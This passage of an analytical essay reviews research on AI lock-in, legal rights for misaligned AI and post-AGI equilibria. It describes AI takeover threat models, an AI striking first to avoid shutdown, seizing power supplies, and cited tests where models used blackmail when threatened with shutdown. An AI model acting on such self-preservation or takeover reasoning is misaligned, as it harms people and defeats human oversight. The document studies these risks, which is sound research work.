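With 27 copies, a file of a billion bits would have about a 0.2% chance of any error in a billion years. This estimate holds only if the copies fail independently. An asteroid could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

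Next, the institution would need AI systems that act on these values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is easier than the usual alignment problem because the systems would need only about human-level ability, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods to test them. If nobody solves even this easier problem, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

Storing an AI perfectly doesn't stop it from changing its mind as it learns. An institution could restart its systems from their original state before important decisions, give several copies the evidence in different orders, and compare their conclusions. A majority vote would remove random changes, but not a change that some argument caused in every copy. A very cautious institution might therefore ban that argument, or even stop all progress in philosophy. Such an institution could preserve a mistaken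 principle as effectively as a good one. And if AI systems can suffer, constantly resetting and testing them might be a serious wrong.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from destroying it. If it already had unrivalled military and economic power, it would mainly need to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for space without permission. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme form of surveillance, in which a separate AI watches each person all the time. They estimate that the computing needed to run a human-level AI cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall below 1% of that output.

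Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that values can be stored and disruption prevented, and less confident that AI can be aligned and its values kept from drifting. They think stability for millions of years on Earth would be easiest, because a society could achieve it by giving up all progress. They also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside possible encounters with aliens.

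The same methods could preserve democratic voting, a ban on certain weapons, the worship of a particular god or the wishes of a dictator. The technology would allow many attractors, or lasting states, and which one a society reached would depend on who first had the power to choose. Early choices could therefore matter for an extremely long time.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would come to similar values after enough thought. Lock-in could also happen gradually, if a government first made itself secure for a few decades and then kept extending that period.

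### Would society settle at all?

Finnveden and colleagues also give a simple reason to expect a society to end up in a lasting state. If it has some fixed chance of entering one each year, it will almost certainly do so eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance that it has entered one reaches 50% after about 690 years and 99% after about 4,600.

Biological evolution gives us reason to doubt that human values will settle, because it hasn't settled in billions of years, although a few species have changed very little. Human values might also drift or move in cycles indefinitely. The chance of settling in a given year could change over time, and it could be zero. Even if an attractor exists, our society may not be in its basin, since history has only one starting point.

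The comparison with biology is limited because evolution depends partly on copying errors, which digital storage can nearly eliminate, and because no species has had the power to stop all the others from evolving. So the doubt is strongest for a world of many independent powers, where selection continues, and weaker for a dominant institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe. Even then, parts of that institution might start to put their own growth first, which Millidge compares to cancer.

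Stable values may be a disadvantage while competition continues, so an institution would probably need to end the competition before it could safely make its values perfectly stable. But anyone powerful enough to end the competition could also lock in bad values.

### The workshops' search for a good stable state

The workshops where Carlsmith and Millidge spoke, organised by David Duvenaud and Jan Kulveit among others, aimed partly to find a better option. After the first one, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which society would respect human interests after AGI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. This was his own judgement, not a formal conclusion of the group. One talk did describe a good equilibrium in which competing states maintain their citizens' welfare, but its model included only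 two states.

The question was still open when the organisers announced a third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley. In the announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they ask what good stable states people might hope to reach and whether any would preserve uncompetitive human values. Christiano was scheduled to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future", so at least one speaker may have had such a state in mind.

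## Changing the outcome by changing the rules: legal rights for misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a stable arrangement that would work even if nobody managed to give AI good values. They assume that an AI's goals conflict with people's and stay that way. They argue that such an AI and humanity would try to destroy each other under today's laws but would trade under different ones. If they are right, the outcome depends on the law as well as the AI's goals, and changing the law could prevent a disaster that nobody knows how to prevent by changing the goals.

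### Why each side would attack first

Their model concerns a moderately powerful AI that can plan around what people will do. It is too capable for people to control reliably, but not capable enough to win a fight without risk. Under current law, it belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch it off, and the police and courts would take the company's side. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to act first. A limited attack would leave the other side able to strike back, so each would aim to disable the other for good.

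The table gives Salib and Goldstein's illustrative payoffs, with the AI's first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the phantom bookings. Each side does better by attacking, even though each would get three times as much from peace as from war. The numbers are based on the assumptions that fighting destroys a lot, the winner keeps the rest, and attacking is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different assumptions would give different games, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other does. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. *From Conflict to Coexistence* points out that formal models of people facing such an AI are rare, so there is little to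 compare their choice with.

Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but had to treat it well enough that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and people would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

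But this works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to share, since the AI needs over 1,000 and people need over 3,000. If attacking an unprepared opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The promise is also hard to believe. Everything the AI gains is something people could otherwise take, so they would always be tempted to withdraw the right.

### Many small trades

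Salib and Goldstein propose to give AI systems the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing back. In their example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side and no exchange is worth 1, while a cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

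A contract between people and an AI not to destroy each other would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it. Small contracts can keep the peace indirectly, without changing what either side wants, because whoever attacks gives up all future trade. If each side earns 3 per exchange, it has earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than it could get from a successful attack.

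The calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value people or an AI may place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But it could also make trade the worse option no matter how many exchanges there are. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With daily exchanges, that limit is about 20% a year, which is easy to meet. If exchanges are yearly, the limit is 0.06% a year, which requires extraordinary patience. A small chance that the other side will attack before the next exchange has the same effect as a discount.

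The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. In reality, an AI would keep the benefits of the computing time it had used and people would keep their vaccines, so only future trade would discourage an attack. An AI that expected just 1,000 more exchanges would compare 3,000 from trade with 5,000 from war, however long the peace had lasted.

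### Peace that depends on trust

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, war remains an equilibrium. A side that is sure the other will attack does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each hunt hare alone if they doubt their partners.

The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth T to each side and a player thinks the other will keep the peace with probability q, trading yields qT on average and attacking yields 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better when q is above 1,000 ÷ (T − 4,000).

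| Value of peaceful trade to each side | Confidence in the other side needed |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

Salib and Goldstein expect enormous gains from trade, so modest trust would be enough. They also think the law can build trust. By giving rights to AI systems that are still weak, people would give up the power to make those systems work for nothing, so doing this would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise made under threat.

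Rights would also make punishment effective, because an AI with property and contracts has something to lose. A court could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AI systems from buying weapons, investing in political influence or improving themselves without human oversight.

### What if people have nothing to sell?

The peace lasts only while people have something to offer AI. An AI might buy their land or machines, but it could do that only once, so in the long run the peace depends on AI wanting their labour. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually outperform people at every task it values. They argue that it could still gain from human labour because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up by doing a task. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she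 pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500.

In one thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to find prime numbers, and it never has enough chips. Suppose repairing its servers with robots would take 10 chip-hours, while designing something a human would accept in exchange for the repairs would take 1. Hiring the human would save the AI 9 chip-hours, which it could use to find primes. This reason to hire the human would remain however clever the AI became, as long as chips were scarce and there were more primes to find.

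The lawyer hires the accountant because she can't do both jobs at once. If she could copy herself for $100, she would do that instead. An AI can copy itself, so its time isn't scarce in this way. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies need chips and electricity, and the supply of one of these will probably limit the number of copies. They would also deny AI systems a right to reproduce, because large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the balance.

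Their argument fails if the resource that limits the AI is also one people need to live. Suppose energy is scarce, and the energy used to feed and house the repairer could instead provide 20 chip-hours. Hiring the repairer saves the AI only 9, so it would gain more by taking the energy. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say the AI would then have strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would build fusion reactors first, which might leave chips as the only limit.

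Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with people is better for an AI than doing without their labour, not that it is better than forcing them to work. An AI that could easily subdue people might make them repair its servers for much less than they would accept as free workers. In the model, the losses it would suffer in a fight prevent this, so people still need some way to do damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest, for example, a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. That would harm the AI far more than it would harm people, who can do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware.

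### What if the AI expects to be stronger later?

Suppose war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect to get 40% by fighting, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

If the AI later becomes strong enough to win 95% of the time, it can expect 76% from war and people can expect 4%. Peace is still possible, but people would get between 4% and 24%. If people see this coming, they may prefer to fight now for an expected 40%. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

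Salib and Goldstein answer that trade makes everyone richer. If peace tripled the world's resources from 100 units to 300, a 24% share would be 72 units, well above the 40 that people could expect from fighting now. But a 4% share would be only 12, and no court could make a dominant AI keep a promise to give them more. So growth makes waiting worthwhile only if people keep enough power to bargain for a decent share. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to limit AI systems' power while investing in defence and in human skills.

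They concede that rights could make things worse. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people, and then attack when people had no chance of winning. They still think rights would help on balance, because war is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. This argument holds only if the first table is right. If people and AI would have left each other alone anyway, giving the AI the means to grow could create a new danger.

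Avoiding war also would not determine how much people own. An AI that spends nothing on comfort can reinvest all its income, so its share of the world's property could rise like that of Assadi's growers. Salib and Goldstein's ban on buying political influence would then have to be enforced against the richest actors in the economy.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

An AI might also hold back without any rights. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy, an idea he takes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Everyone has a strength s between 0 and 1, and anyone can take everything owned by weaker people. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength. If it acquires strength y, it can take all the resources owned by people weaker than y, at a cost c(y), so it chooses y to maximise

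∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y),

where f(s) is what people of strength s own.

Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly across all levels of strength. If the cost is 40y², each additional unit of strength would bring in 100 units and cost at most 80, so the AI keeps gaining power until it can take everything. It spends 40 units on power and has 60 left for paperclips. If the cost is 100y², it stops at y = 0.5, where it takes 50 units, spends 25 and keeps 25. Whether the AI takes over therefore depends on the cost of power as well as on the AI's goal.

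Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist whose goal is power. The paperclip maker would then face the same problem with its specialist that people face with the paperclip maker. The specialist would want something different, want more than its creator had, and be stronger. It would use everything to gain more power and give nothing back. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker, foreseeing this, would never switch the specialist on.

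The argument has several weak points:

- The AI might improve itself directly, for example by adding computing power or rewriting its own code, without creating a separate agent.
- It might make a specialist that shares its goal. A copy that also wanted paperclips would have no reason to keep the resources for itself, so an AI that could copy itself reliably would have solved its control problem.
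- It might take the risk. If holding back gives it 1 unit and a powerful specialist has a 5% chance of being loyal and delivering 60, the gamble is worth 3 on average.
- People might build an AI whose goal is power, perhaps for war. Gans's result covers only AI systems that have some other goal.

Gans acknowledges that his approach cannot rule out the destruction of humanity. But his model and Salib and Goldstein's complement each other, because an AI with secure property and a steady income has more to lose by creating a specialist it can't control. If the AI could expect 10 units from peaceful trade, the gamble above would no longer be worthwhile.

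### Has coexistence worked before?

Salib and Goldstein support their proposal by pointing out that people with conflicting goals often live side by side without destroying one another. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

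The experiment is the strongest of these results, because the others may partly reflect people's preference for trading with those they already get on with. Trade also doesn't always prevent conflict. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among the wars that may have been caused by fear of a rival's growing power.

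The usual reply to the argument from history is that the parties had similar power. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided all-out war while each could destroy the other. When one side is much weaker, being useful may not protect it. In Portugal, the Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their wealth, although this frightened away other traders and damaged the country's economy. The people who took the merchants' property didn't bear most of the loss.

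Equal power isn't strictly necessary. Small cleaner fish swim safely into predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth, because a predator gains more from clean teeth than from one small meal. Foreign companies can usually enforce contracts in countries where they cannot vote, because a government that robbed them would lose their business. But a company can leave or ask its own government for help, and the fish provide a service the predator can't perform for itself. An AI that could do everything people do would depend on them much less, and people would have nowhere else to go.

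Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give another reason to worry about unequal power. Language models learn from records of human dealings, which include fair bargains but also ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. Sornette and colleagues place blackmail at the far end of the same range. They argue that models cooperate by default because most everyday dealings are cooperative, and turn to coercion when one side has leverage over the other or when someone threatens to shut them down. They cite simulated tests by Anthropic in which many leading models resorted to blackmail or similar strategies under such pressure.

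If this is right, removing the threat of shutdown should make an AI less likely to use coercion, as Salib and Goldstein hope. But an AI trained on human history might also coerce people once it became more powerful than them, even if it had traded fairly with them as an equal. Sornette and colleagues interpret these results but don't run a test that could separate the effect of the situation from that of the model's goals.

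### Whose objective is it?

Sornette and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to blaming flawed goals. They consider the idea of a universally moral AI ill-defined because human morality varies between groups, situations and periods. If society has no single objective, there may be no standard for judging an AI's objective to be wrong.

A small example shows how far this objection reaches. Three people rank four ways for an AI to use a city's land.

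| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals | Parks | Housing | Only data centres |
| Ben | Parks | Housing | Hospitals | Only data centres |
| Cleo | Housing | Hospitals | Parks | Only data centres |

Two of the three people prefer hospitals to parks, two prefer parks to housing, and two prefer housing to hospitals. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, so the group has no first choice for the AI to discover. *Aligned with Whom?* acknowledges that no general method avoids this kind of problem. More data about the three people wouldn't help, and their rankings might change in response to what the AI did, as people's tastes can when they use recommender systems.

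All three nevertheless put the data centres last. An objective that led an AI to leave no land for people would be wrong by every standard in the group, even though no objective is right by all of them. The same is true of objectives that leave out oxygen or drinking water. So the disagreement shows that no single target is correct, but not that all targets are equally dangerous.

Targets that people disagree about can also differ in how much harm they do. If the AI builds hospitals but the city can still change its mind, Ben may win the next vote. If the AI prevents anyone from ever changing the plan, he has lost permanently, and so has Ana if she later prefers parks. More accurate measurements of people's preferences can't settle the choice between hospitals, parks and housing. The city needs a procedure that supporters of all three can accept, such as taking turns or voting again every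 few years, and an AI that will abide by the result.
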